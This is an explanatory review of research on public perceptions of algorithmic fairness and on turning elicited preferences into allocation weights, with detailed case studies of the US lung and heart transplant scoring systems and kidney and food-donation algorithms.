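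| Gender | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Race | +0.19 | no clear effect |

Liberals and conservatives ranked the inputs in almost the same order, but they disagreed about whether some of them were fair. The researchers' model predicts that a very liberal respondent would rate juvenile misdemeanours 3.4 and an otherwise identical very conservative respondent would rate them 5.0, where 4 is neutral. If courts kept every input rated above neutral, they might therefore use these records in a conservative county and drop them in a liberal one. If they kept only the three highest-rated inputs, both counties would probably end up with much the same list.

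Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that conservatives tend to explain crime by individual responsibility and liberals by social conditions. Part of the gap could arise because conservatives approve of the whole tool or give higher ratings in general, but that would not explain why politics mattered nearly twice as much for juvenile records as for adult ones. Starke and colleagues also report that, in an earlier survey, liberals' ratings fell more than conservatives' when an input increased disparity between groups.

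People who had attended a bail hearing were much less willing to use juvenile records. They may have seen how courts treat these records, or they may have been defendants with a grievance, and the data can't show which. They made up only about 15% of the sample, roughly 48 people. Even fewer participants worked in law, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of working in law.

Two weaker results deserve less attention. Men rated the use of race 0.27 points fairer than other participants did, and white participants rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.41 points less fair. The researchers tested ten characteristics against eight inputs, and about four of those 80 tests would pass the usual threshold by chance. The result for white participants does fit earlier research, and gender may matter more in other settings. In a study by Pierson, women were less likely than men to want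 a system to consider gender when recommending university courses.

### People the surveys miss

To correct the usual bias of online samples, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited extra conservatives, men, and people who had served on a jury, been to prison or been the victim of a crime. Even so, 51% of the sample leaned liberal or Democratic, compared with 33% of the US public, and 61% had a degree, compared with 30%. The political imbalance probably made little difference to the average rating. A rough calculation from the 0.24-point effect suggests that it would have been less than a tenth of a point higher in a politically representative sample.

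Correcting for people who are not in the data at all is much harder. Of the 39 studies in the 2021 version of the Starke review, 23 took place in the United States, two each in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, and one each in Germany, South Korea and China. Four covered several countries, and five did not specify a country.

A few studies in Western countries have focused on people who are more likely to suffer from a biased system. Woodruff and colleagues (2018) held workshops with members of marginalised groups. According to Starke and colleagues, participants connected unfair algorithms with national debates about ethnic and economic inequality. A designer who presents unfairness as a fault in one model may therefore be addressing a narrower complaint than the one people are making. Such workshops can reveal concerns that a rating scale would miss, but they cannot show how common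 those concerns are or whether other groups share them.

Direct comparisons between groups show smaller differences. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) describes a study by Bedemariam and Wessel in which 282 online workers applied for a paid task and learned that a person or an AI system had accepted or rejected them. Black and white respondents differed only slightly, but Black respondents more often wrote that a human can recognise qualities an AI cannot, and that an AI only follows its programming.

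Fairness research may need different categories outside the West. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other specialists with long experience of marginalised communities in India or of social justice work. They argue that fairness research reflects American conditions when it focuses on race and gender and assumes that records represent people reasonably well. In India, caste and religion are central to discrimination. About half the population had no internet access at the time, so models learned mostly from the online data of middle-class men.

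India's reservations policy, which sets aside public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes, also complicates the standard metrics. To fill a reserved place, an algorithm may have to accept someone from one group with a score that would get someone from another group rejected. The policy itself could then count as a fault under a test for equal opportunity.

The interviewees were experts, so the study does not show how most Indians would rate a lending model. It is better evidence of what a survey in India would need to cover. A questionnaire copied from the American bail studies would let people object to the use of race but not caste.

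Sambasivan and colleagues cite a study of seven countries in which children everywhere disliked getting less than a peer, but a dislike of getting more was more common in the West. In another study, children from a partly hunter-gatherer African society shared rewards more equally than children from two other cultures and gave merit only a limited role. Although the children weren't judging algorithms, these differences are another reason not to assume that the proportional loan split American workers preferred would be equally popular everywhere.

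A better sampling method can solve part of the problem. Szafran and Bach used a German panel recruited by probability sampling instead of volunteers from an online marketplace. Respondents judged hypothetical automated decisions and explained their ratings in their own words. The researchers found 23 kinds of reason in 3,697 written answers and grouped them under the role of humans, faults in the data, the social effects of AI, and the properties of AI. Rating scales that offer only a few reasons would miss many of these. But people in a representative sample can still misunderstand a question, and a German sample can't show what people in India think.

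### Do people understand the rule they are judging?

In the first study of *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020), 147 people read a plain-language version of demographic parity and answered nine questions about what it allowed. One question was whether a hiring manager following the rule could always make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The answer is no, because the manager may have to pass over some of the strongest applicants if most of them are men.

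Participants got an average of 6.2 questions right. Those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. This suggests that some of a metric's support could come from people who do not know what it does.

The second study, with 349 people, supports a much weaker version of that claim. Each participant read one of four hiring rules: demographic parity, equal error rates, or one of two rules that compare a single type of error. People with higher comprehension scores again liked their rule less, but the correlation was only −0.11, so comprehension accounted for about 1% of the variation in liking. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule also see its costs. The correlation could also arise because people who skim a survey tend to click "agree" and get more questions wrong.

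Participants in the second study understood the rule poorly. They scored 53% on average, and guessing could have earned nearly that much because most of the questions were true/false or yes/no. Their confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores, so researchers can't check understanding by asking participants whether they understood.

In the first study, 57 of 146 participants said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of a correct decision. They averaged below five on the comprehension test, while people who used only the stated rule averaged about seven. Without the test, researchers would have mistaken their opinions for opinions about demographic parity.

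Participants had the most trouble with the rule that equal shares of qualified men and women must fail to get an offer, scoring about 11 percentage points lower on it than on demographic parity. The rule is equal opportunity stated in the negative, because if 30% of qualified applicants in each group miss out, 70% succeed. Several participants wrote that they didn't understand why qualified applicants were not hired. A positive wording might have helped, but the researchers did not try one.

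Other details can change people's judgments even when they understand the result. Starke and colleagues report an experiment in which respondents accepted a discriminatory outcome more readily when they believed an algorithm, rather than a person, had produced it. Some may have reasoned that an algorithm has no malicious intent, which is a moral judgment rather than a mistake. The charts and supporting arguments described earlier also affected answers, but they are harder to defend as reasons for a different judgment. Researchers can at least write several versions of a question, assign them at random, and report whether the result holds across all of them.

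There is little evidence that teaching people improves their comprehension. Saha and colleagues added diagrams to their second study but did not test them against plain text. The experiment by Nyarko and colleagues shows that information can change people's answers, but not that it improves their understanding. General technical knowledge has no consistent effect on how fair people think algorithms are. Starke and colleagues report that people who knew more about programming thought algorithms less fair in one study, while people who knew more about the field thought them fairer in another.

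Researchers could also discard everyone who fails a comprehension test, but this would create a new bias. In Saha's second study, people with a degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. Removing low scorers would leave a better-informed sample with fewer of the people biased systems may hurt most. Explaining the rule again until most people pass would take longer, but it would keep more of those people in the study.

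### What does a fairness rating measure?

Even a well-informed answer is hard to interpret if the question is vague. Starke and colleagues found seven studies that measured fairness with a single question, along the lines of "how fair did you perceive the decision?" Two people who both answer 3 out of 7 may want different changes, because one may be objecting to the result and the other to the inputs, the lack of an appeal, or the use of a computer.

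Another 16 studies adapted longer scales written for human decisions. These scales ask separately about the outcome, the procedure and the explanation, so researchers can tell which of them a low rating refers to. None of the 39 studies used a scale that had been validated for algorithms. Validation means checking that the questions on a scale measure the same thing, that people give similar answers when they take it again, and that the scores relate to other measures as expected.

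Saha's comprehension test shows why researchers can't assume that a scale will work in a new setting. In the first study, the nine questions met a common standard for internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.71. This statistic approaches 1 when people who do well on one question also do well on the others. When the researchers used the same questions for four rules, alpha fell to 0.38. They dropped the questions that fitted badly, leaving four to eight for each rule. The adjusted scores are more consistent, but comparisons between rules now partly use different questions.

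*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a questionnaire for Bangladesh, with Bangla and English side by side and paper forms or spoken help for people who need them. It covers ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. For each, it asks about awareness of unfairness, harms and benefits, and the control people expect.

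The researchers plan to survey 450 to 500 people, at least a quarter of them from rural areas. When they described the study, they had tried the questionnaire on only eight to ten people and were still collecting data. They have not reported any of the checks needed to validate the questionnaire as a scale. Its five scenarios leave out loans, bail and medical treatment, so it would need new questions before a bank or a court could use it.

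### Asking the same person again

Most surveys include each question only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the order of the patients and of their details, and mixed the repeated pairs with dozens of new ones. They analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in the other.

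In one difficult pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had been waiting for five years and could work ten hours a week afterwards. The second would gain 20 years, had been waiting for seven and could work 30 hours. The patients also differed in weight and in how many elderly relatives depended on them. Across all sessions, participants chose the first patient 63% of the time. On average, each person gave the answer they chose most often 86% of the time.

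That figure makes people look more consistent than they were. Someone who tossed a coin every time would still score about 60%, because one side always comes up at least half the time. A person who scores 86% will contradict themselves about a quarter of the time if asked the same question twice. But in the pairs designed to be easy, people made their usual choice about 99% of the time.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and when asked to do so they reversed less than 2% of the repeated ones. On difficult pairs, they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, and found that answers changed most when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. Some people may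 have been torn and others may not have minded which patient they chose, but the survey made everyone pick one.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. This gap is not a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used answers from all their sessions and so contained less noise. Even simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule reached only 89%, because a single session provides too few answers to recover the rule exactly.

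Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from a person's usual choice, depending on the pair. More than 800 others passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions. If the people who stayed were more conscientious, the general public may be less consistent than these figures suggest.

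Some participants changed in an orderly way, coming to rely more on the factor that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, with people taking shortcuts to finish, or moral learning, with people working out what they care about as they practise. A designer would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and respect those caused by learning, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone. Other participants kept shifting the weight they gave to different factors, and models predicted their choices much less accurately.

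Asking people the same question repeatedly shows a designer which answers not to rely on, but it does not make those answers reliable. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added a measure of each person's consistency to models that predicted which patient that person would choose to receive a kidney. Accuracy rose in four of six comparisons and fell in the other two, always by less than one percentage point. This is unsurprising, because knowing that someone often changes their mind does not show which patient they will choose next.

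Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking people again when the stakes are high and the cases are difficult, but accept a single survey when the answer is likely to be clear. A "can't decide" option would also help to distinguish indifference from a firm preference that changed.

### Telling values from misunderstanding

Two people may disagree about whether a bail model should use juvenile records. One may think it wrong to hold a childhood offence against an adult, however well it predicts. The other may support using the records only because they believe the records predict missed court dates. Lindermayr and colleagues hypothesise that people judge a system by their own picture of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. They have not yet collected data to test this, but if they are right, people with the same values could give opposite ratings because they imagine the system working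 differently.

A study could separate these explanations by asking people for their factual beliefs as well as their verdicts. A randomly chosen half would then read a short lesson on what the records predict and whether police treat young people equally, while the other half would read something unrelated. People on both sides of the argument should approve the lesson, so that it informs participants without steering them. A few days later, everyone would take a comprehension test and give their verdict again.

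The second group, which gets no lesson, matters because some people will change their answers without learning anything. Suppose 60% of liberals and 30% of conservatives initially call the input unfair, and those figures barely change in that group. If the lesson cuts the 30-point gap to 10, most of the disagreement was about facts. If the gap stays at 30 among people who pass the test, they probably disagree about values, or about some fact the lesson left out.

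Asking each question twice in every session would also help researchers tell noise from change. Someone who contradicts themselves within ten minutes is probably undecided, but if they give the same answer both times on Monday and the opposite answer both times on Friday, they may have changed their mind, and the researcher can ask why.

Researchers could test whether an objection depends on the facts by asking participants to imagine that juvenile records predict missed court dates very accurately and that police have treated every child alike. If a participant still thinks it is unfair to use those records, better data will not resolve the objection.

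Teaching people what a fairness rule means might also widen their disagreement. Two people can both approve of demographic parity because each has misread it, and discover that they disagree only when someone explains it. A researcher who treated their initial agreement as proof that they understood the rule would be wrong.

The results of group discussion, which changed some votes in the earlier study by van Berkel and colleagues, need similarly careful interpretation. Rasel and colleagues describe an online tool that lets several people take turns adjusting a dataset and see the effects. They report that users typically reached consensus within five rounds. The users may have persuaded one another, or some may have given in to finish the task. Asking each person for a private verdict before the discussion, straight after it and again a week later would help show which had happened.

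## How are people's judgments turned into numbers in an algorithm?

A computer needs a general rule to apply, but people's answers are judgments on particular questions, even when they understand the questions and answer consistently. When donor lungs become available, the rule has to rank every suitable patient, including patients nobody had in mind when they answered. Designers usually derive this rule through preference elicitation, which means asking people structured questions to infer how much weight they give each consideration. Designers choose the attributes that may count, ask people to compare them, fit weights to the answers, combine different people's weights, and run the resulting rule on real cases.

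### From comparisons to a score

Most of these rules add up points:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a patient's rating on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that attribute. The weights add up to 1. When a formula like this describes what a person prefers, economists call it a linear utility model. In a linear model, equal increases in an attribute's rating add equal numbers of points, whatever the patient's other ratings are.

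Few people could state their own weights, so researchers infer them from comparisons. One common method is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s. A person sees two attributes at a time and says which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance).

Suppose Maria thinks urgency should count twice as much as survival after a transplant, and survival twice as much as distance. She also thinks urgency should count four times as much as distance. Her answers go into a grid, where each number shows how many times as much the factor in that row should count as the factor in that column.

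| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4/7 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/7 |
| Distance | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/7 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. The three means add up to 3.5, and dividing each by 3.5 gives weights of about 57%, 29% and 14%.

Maria's answers are consistent, because two times two is four. If she had said that urgency was nine times as important as distance, no set of weights would match all three answers, and the same calculation would give compromise weights of about 65%, 25% and 10%. Saaty used a consistency ratio to measure such conflicts and suggested that people reconsider their answers if it exceeded 0.1. In this example, Maria's ratio would be about 0.06, which is below that threshold.

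Changing her answer can still decide who gets the lungs. Sam is very ill and far from the donor hospital, while Tara is less ill, more likely to do well and much closer.

| | Urgency | Survival | Closeness | Score with first weights | Score with second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Tara | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Tara comes first if Maria answers "four", but Sam does if she answers "nine". This is uncomfortable because people often change their answers to difficult comparisons.

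Someone also has to decide how to turn facts into ratings between 0 and 1, because a weight's effect depends on the scale used. If the distance scale runs from 0 to 5,000 miles, a weight of 1/7 means that an extra 100 miles lowers a patient's score by about 0.003 points. If it runs from 0 to 500 miles, the same 100 miles lowers the score by ten times as much, and Maria never said which scale she had in mind.

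### Weighting the US lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which US patients receive offers of donor organs. Until March 2023, it sorted lung candidates into groups by age, blood type and distance from the donor hospital, then ranked most candidates in each group by a lung allocation score. That score gave urgency, meaning how long a patient could expect to live without a transplant, twice the weight of expected survival in the year after one. Because of the hard boundaries between groups, a severely ill candidate with a score of 90 who was 251 nautical miles away could rank below a closer candidate with a score of 30 (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021, *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*).

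The network wanted to replace the groups with a single composite score, a plan it called continuous distribution. As a baseline, Stewart and colleagues estimated the weights implicit in the old rules. They looked for the linear score that best reproduced 6,466 rankings the computer had produced for adult donors in 2018. In that score, distance accounted for about 81% of the total weight. The figure is so high partly because it is based on comparing a hospital next to the donor with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With the same estimates and a maximum distance of 1,000 miles, it falls to about 48%.

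The network then asked people what the weights should be. In *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, Alcorn (2020) reports that 196 people completed an AHP exercise online. They made 15 comparisons to cover every pair of six attributes, plus one about two kinds of efficiency. Those who finished in one session took eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds per comparison.

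Participants also weighed the two parts of the existing lung allocation score against each other. The general public gave urgency 36% and survival after transplant 64%, almost the reverse of the 67% and 33% then in force. However, the minutes of a committee meeting show that only 5% of participants, about ten people, were classed as "general public/other" (OPTN, 2020). Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% and patients 31%, and many of the patients came from the Washington area because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Network staff said that informed participation mattered more than a large sample. That is a reasonable aim for a consultation, but it means the 36% cannot be taken as the view of the American public.

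The evidence that participants wanted survival to count for more is firmer, because every group gave it more weight than the old score did. Even the hospital professionals, who stayed closest to the old score, gave survival 44%. The OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee, which had done the exercise separately, gave survival less weight than the old score did, at about 25%.

The table compares the full sets of weights. The participants' column counts six groups equally, from hospital professionals to the general public.

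| Attribute | Participants, 2020 | Committee, 2020 | Adopted, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% | 25% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 18% | 19% | 15% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Alcorn's report lists the committee's weight on biology as 10%, but the committee's column then adds up to only 91%. A weight of 19% brings the total to 100% and fits the report's other figures, in which biology ranks above survival and the committee's weights on the three equity-related attributes total 54%. The participants' column adds up to 98%, which rounding could explain.

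### What the participants thought they were weighing

At the committee's next meeting, network staff restated the weights as exchange rates, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2020). Under the old rules, as Stewart and colleagues had approximated them, having one day less to live on the waiting list counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. The equivalent distance was 27 nautical miles under the participants' weights and 47 under the committee's. One member found the distances unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers.

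The network had considered a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between detailed scenarios, such as two patients with stated life expectancies and distances. Staff rejected it because they thought it worked less well with patients. AHP may be easier to complete, but some patients still told a committee member that it made them feel they were playing God. It also lets people say that urgency is "strongly" more important than distance without learning how far their answer would allow donor lungs to be flown.

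Participants and committee members may have had different kinds of survival in mind. The exercise defined survival as living for one year after a transplant, but many participants' comments were about living longer than that. Committee members said they had followed the definition and would have answered differently about long-term survival. According to their chair, it is "almost a given" that recipients live for a year, so one-year survival does little to separate candidates. People with identical values could therefore have produced the gap between 10% and 19% by interpreting "survival" differently.

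The score adopted in 2023 measures survival over five years and gives it the same weight as urgency. These weights are similar to the participants' 18% and 19%, but participants had given theirs to a different attribute.

Equal weights also don't give the two attributes equal influence, because the score converts them into points differently. Let L be the number of days a candidate can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and S the number of days in the five years after one. The 2023 formulas were:

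urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − L/365) − 1) / 24

survival points = 25 × S / 1,826

A candidate expected to live for half of the next year gets only about 4 of the 25 urgency points, whereas one expected to live for half of the five years after a transplant gets 12.5 survival points. The urgency curve is steep for the sickest candidates, for whom one less expected day on the waiting list adds as many points as about 17 more days after the transplant. For the healthiest candidates, it adds as many as two-thirds of a day. The participants' weights, on the one-year scale they used, implied a constant rate of about 0.9 days after the transplant for each day lost on the waiting list. The shape of the urgency curve influences who gets lungs at least as much as choosing a weight of 20% or 25%, but participants judged only the weights.

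### Who settled the weights, and what happened next

The committee chose the final weights, and the OPTN's board of directors approved them. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) presented the proposal to the board that December. The weights did not come directly from a vote. In an informal poll during the October 2020 meeting, nine members put urgency above survival, three put survival first and two called them equal, but the adopted weights for the two are equal. Ten members wanted to give no priority to people who had once donated an organ, but the final weights kept 5% for them.

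Simulations had a clearer influence. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) tested six sets of weights on patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Under the old rules, 435 of the simulated patients died waiting. The table shows the deaths under each alternative.

| Weight on ease of placement | Urgency and survival equal | Urgency counts double |
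|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The committee adopted equal weights, the version with 260 deaths, although doubling the weight on urgency would have prevented another 29. Equal weights gave more lungs to the people who could expect to live longest after a transplant. It is hard to tell from the simulation whether this gained enough years of life to justify the extra deaths, because the simulation followed recipients for only two years and survival was similar in most groups whichever weights were used.

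*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes another tool that the committee used. A user stated the results they wanted, such as the fewest deaths with a median journey of no more than 200 nautical miles, and the software found weights to achieve them. The analysis suggested that lowering the weight on ease of placement below 10% would make lungs travel further without saving many more lives, while raising it above 10% would increase deaths at a significant rate. The committee chose 10%. A similar analysis helped justify keeping the weight on blood type low, at 5%, because a large weight would have helped patients with type O blood but disadvantaged everyone else.

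The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. OPTN (2024) compared its first year with the year before. The transplant rate rose by 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, and the rate at which people died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%, from 24 to 17. A comparison of two years can't separate the effect of the score from other changes, such as in the supply of donor lungs. The simulations had predicted fewer deaths but a slightly lower transplant rate, so something they did not capture probably contributed. The 2024 annual report from OPTN/SRTR describes only a modest decline over the past decade in adult deaths before transplant, to 16.2 per 100 patient-years, while the people waiting became older and sicker.

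In September 2023 the network revised the score's points for blood type to improve access for patients with type O. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network documented a rise in organs going to patients out of sequence, which correlated with the introduction of the new score. When an organ is given out of sequence, the weights no longer decide who gets it. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes the board's response, an emergency change that has applied since 7 May 2026. The change raised the weight on ease of placement from 10% to 15% and reduced every other weight in proportion, so urgency and survival each fell from 25% to 23.6%.

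The board also replaced the distance scale, so the change is larger than an increase of five percentage points suggests. Under the 2023 formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.25 points less than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points. If everything else is equal, the more distant candidate now needs about 23 more months of expected survival over the five years after a transplant to make up the difference, up from about three.

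The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, quotes minutes showing that the Lung Committee had voted unanimously against changing the points. In public comments collected on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* web page, the American Society of Transplantation supported the change's aim of reducing out-of-sequence offers but warned that early modelling suggested lower transplant rates for some groups. It asked the network to monitor children, short people and patients with type O blood, among others. The change lapses after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

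### Learning from choices between cases

In AHP, people judge attributes in the abstract. In other projects, they decide particular cases and a computer infers the weights from their decisions. Min Kyung Lee, who ran the experiments on managers and algorithms described earlier, used this approach with colleagues in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food and sends volunteers to deliver it to charities. Someone has to choose a charity for each donation, and the closest one may not be the one whose clients need the food most.

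Donors, volunteers, charities and the non-profit's staff chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in things such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the fitted model and pick whichever represented them better. This let them reject a model that did not reflect their views, an option that participants in the lung exercise did not have.

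When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda vote. With three charities, each model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third, and the charity with the most points comes first. Lee and colleagues found that taking part made the procedure seem fairer to participants, and that the algorithm distributed food better than the non-profit's earlier practice. Because the models stay separate until the vote, a participant can see how her own model ranked the recipients and whether the others outvoted it.

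In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues applied a similar idea to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. When several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients, the algorithm needs a way to choose among them. The researchers first asked people which facts about a patient should count. They then built eight profiles from three of those facts: age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or heavy) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). Participants chose between two profiles at a time.

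To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone picks profile i over profile j is

wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If one profile has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 0.25, the model predicts that people will pick the first 80% of the time. Each weight therefore reflects how often people choose a profile, which is not quite the same as how much more they think such a patient deserves a kidney. If everyone thinks a 30-year-old should come barely ahead of a 70-year-old, they will all choose the 30-year-old, and the model will give the two profiles very different weights.

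In simulations, prioritising patients changed who received kidneys, compared with treating all profiles alike, but the exact weights had hardly any effect beyond the order they put the profiles in. This is partly because the algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants and used the weights only to break ties. If one set of swaps would help Ana and Ben and another would help Ana and Carl, the choice depends only on whether Ben's profile ranks above Carl's. Exact weights could matter if the choice were between helping Ana and Ben and helping Carl and Dora, but such cases evidently made little difference overall.

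This finding should not reassure anyone designing a lung score. Freedman and colleagues gave a weight to each type of patient, so small changes in the weights usually did not change the order. In the lung score, the weights are attached to attributes and determine the order, as the example of Sam and Tara showed.

### Asking about the results of the whole system

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that all these questions confuse means with ends. Someone who says that urgent patients should come first may really want fewer people to die waiting, and giving urgency a large weight may not be the best way to achieve that. The researchers therefore ask people which results they want and use a computer to find a rule that produces them.

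The OPTN is considering a composite score for hearts too. It has published a preliminary list of patient attributes, but as of early 2026 nobody had proposed weights for them, according to *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026).

Participants in the heart study compared two imaginary versions of the national system on six objectives. In one example, option B would give each heart recipient 0.7 more years of life than option A and prevent 692 deaths a year on the waiting list. But it would mean 95 fewer transplants a year within 12 months of listing, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or say the choice was too close to call.

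If a participant prefers option B, her weights must give B the higher total, so the program discards every set of weights that doesn't. It then picks a new pair of options so that about half the remaining sets favor each one. After up to 30 such questions, the program switches to a second procedure, which is certain to reach the required precision if the person answers consistently. Participants needed between 17 and 74 questions, and about 40 on average.

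The method works this quickly only because it assumes a linear utility model. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. They tested the assumption with ten further questions per person, and the fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". For the 13 people who had also explained their choices in words, the linear model predicted 82% of the answers, while language models that read the explanations predicted 79% at best. That gap is four answers out of 130, which is weak evidence that the language models did worse, but they don't seem to have improved the predictions.

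The average weights were:

| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Surviving a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Getting a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
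| Shorter journeys for donor hearts | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The researchers used these weights to design an allocation policy and tested it on records from April to December 2019. They compared the new policy and the current US policy with the best possible score, which would require knowing in advance which donors and patients would appear. The current policy achieved 66% of that score and the new policy achieved 95%.

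Most of the improvement comes from one objective, the average number of years gained per heart, which rose from 4.5 to 10.1. Survival on the waiting list rose only from 87.3% to 87.4%. A much simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years, scored 0.92. Learning people's weights therefore added 0.03 to what a designer could have achieved by guessing that years of life matter most. Part of that gain was in something participants cared about, the share of waiting patients from disadvantaged communities who received a heart, which was 66% under the new policy and 61% under the simpler one.

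The weights also come from only 26 people in academic communities, so 0.95 measures how well the policy serves their average preferences. Patients, surgeons or the wider public might have different preferences.

Asking about results has an advantage over the lung exercise because participants see numbers of deaths and transplants instead of having to imagine what a weight would do. But totals may not show how a policy achieves them. A participant might approve of a policy that adds 0.7 years per heart, then object on learning that it does so by passing over almost everyone above a certain age. The bail studies showed that people judge the inputs to a decision as well as its results. Designers could first ask which results people want, and then whether they accept the rule that would produce them.

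### Combining people who disagree

Every method described so far produces a different set of weights for each person. Designers have to merge these sets, and how they do so can change the result even if each person's weights are exactly right.

The first decision is whether to give equal weight to each person or to each group. In the lung exercise, about 86 hospital professionals and 10 members of the public took part. When weight was split between urgency and survival, the professionals gave urgency 56% on average and the public gave it 36%. Counting those 96 people equally would give urgency 54%, while counting the two groups equally would give it 46%. Alcorn presents the results both ways, because a headcount favours the hospital professionals. But counting all six groups equally gives each member of the public about nine times as much influence as each professional. It also gives a sixth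 of the total weight to staff of organ procurement organisations, who made up 9% of participants and were the only group to put past donors first.

Neither method is neutral. Giving each participant equal weight makes sense if the participants are a fair sample of the people whose views should count, which they were not here. Giving each group equal weight makes sense if each group knows something the others don't, but someone has to decide what the groups are. Splitting patients into those still waiting for new lungs and those who already have them would have doubled patients' influence.

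Designers must then choose between averaging people's weights and holding a vote. Zilberstein and colleagues take the average, and show that a policy that maximises the average person's score also maximises the total of everyone's scores. But an average can hide sharp disagreement. In the heart study, the weight on biologically disadvantaged patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, a few people must have given it a large weight while most gave it very little.

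Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If three people want urgency to have 36%, 50% and 75% of the weight, the average is 54%. The third person can raise it to 62% by claiming to want 100%. The median stays at 50% either way, so it is a safer choice when participants have a stake in the result.

Votes have different weaknesses, one of which is that removing a losing option can change the winner. Suppose three of five models in the food system rank the charities A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Under Borda, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B receives the food. If C is closed that day, the models rank only A and B. Three rank A first and two rank B first, so A receives the food, even though every model still ranks A and B in the same order as before and C would have lost anyway.

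In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work whatever rankings people submit. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person may dictate the result.

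The theorem means that every voting rule will break at least one condition for some possible set of rankings. The breach may be rare or unimportant, so the theorem does not show that combining judgments is hopeless or that the result is always arbitrary. Borda breaks the third condition, as the example with the closed charity shows. A food charity can reasonably accept that, especially if the charities near the top of the ranking have almost equal claims to the food.

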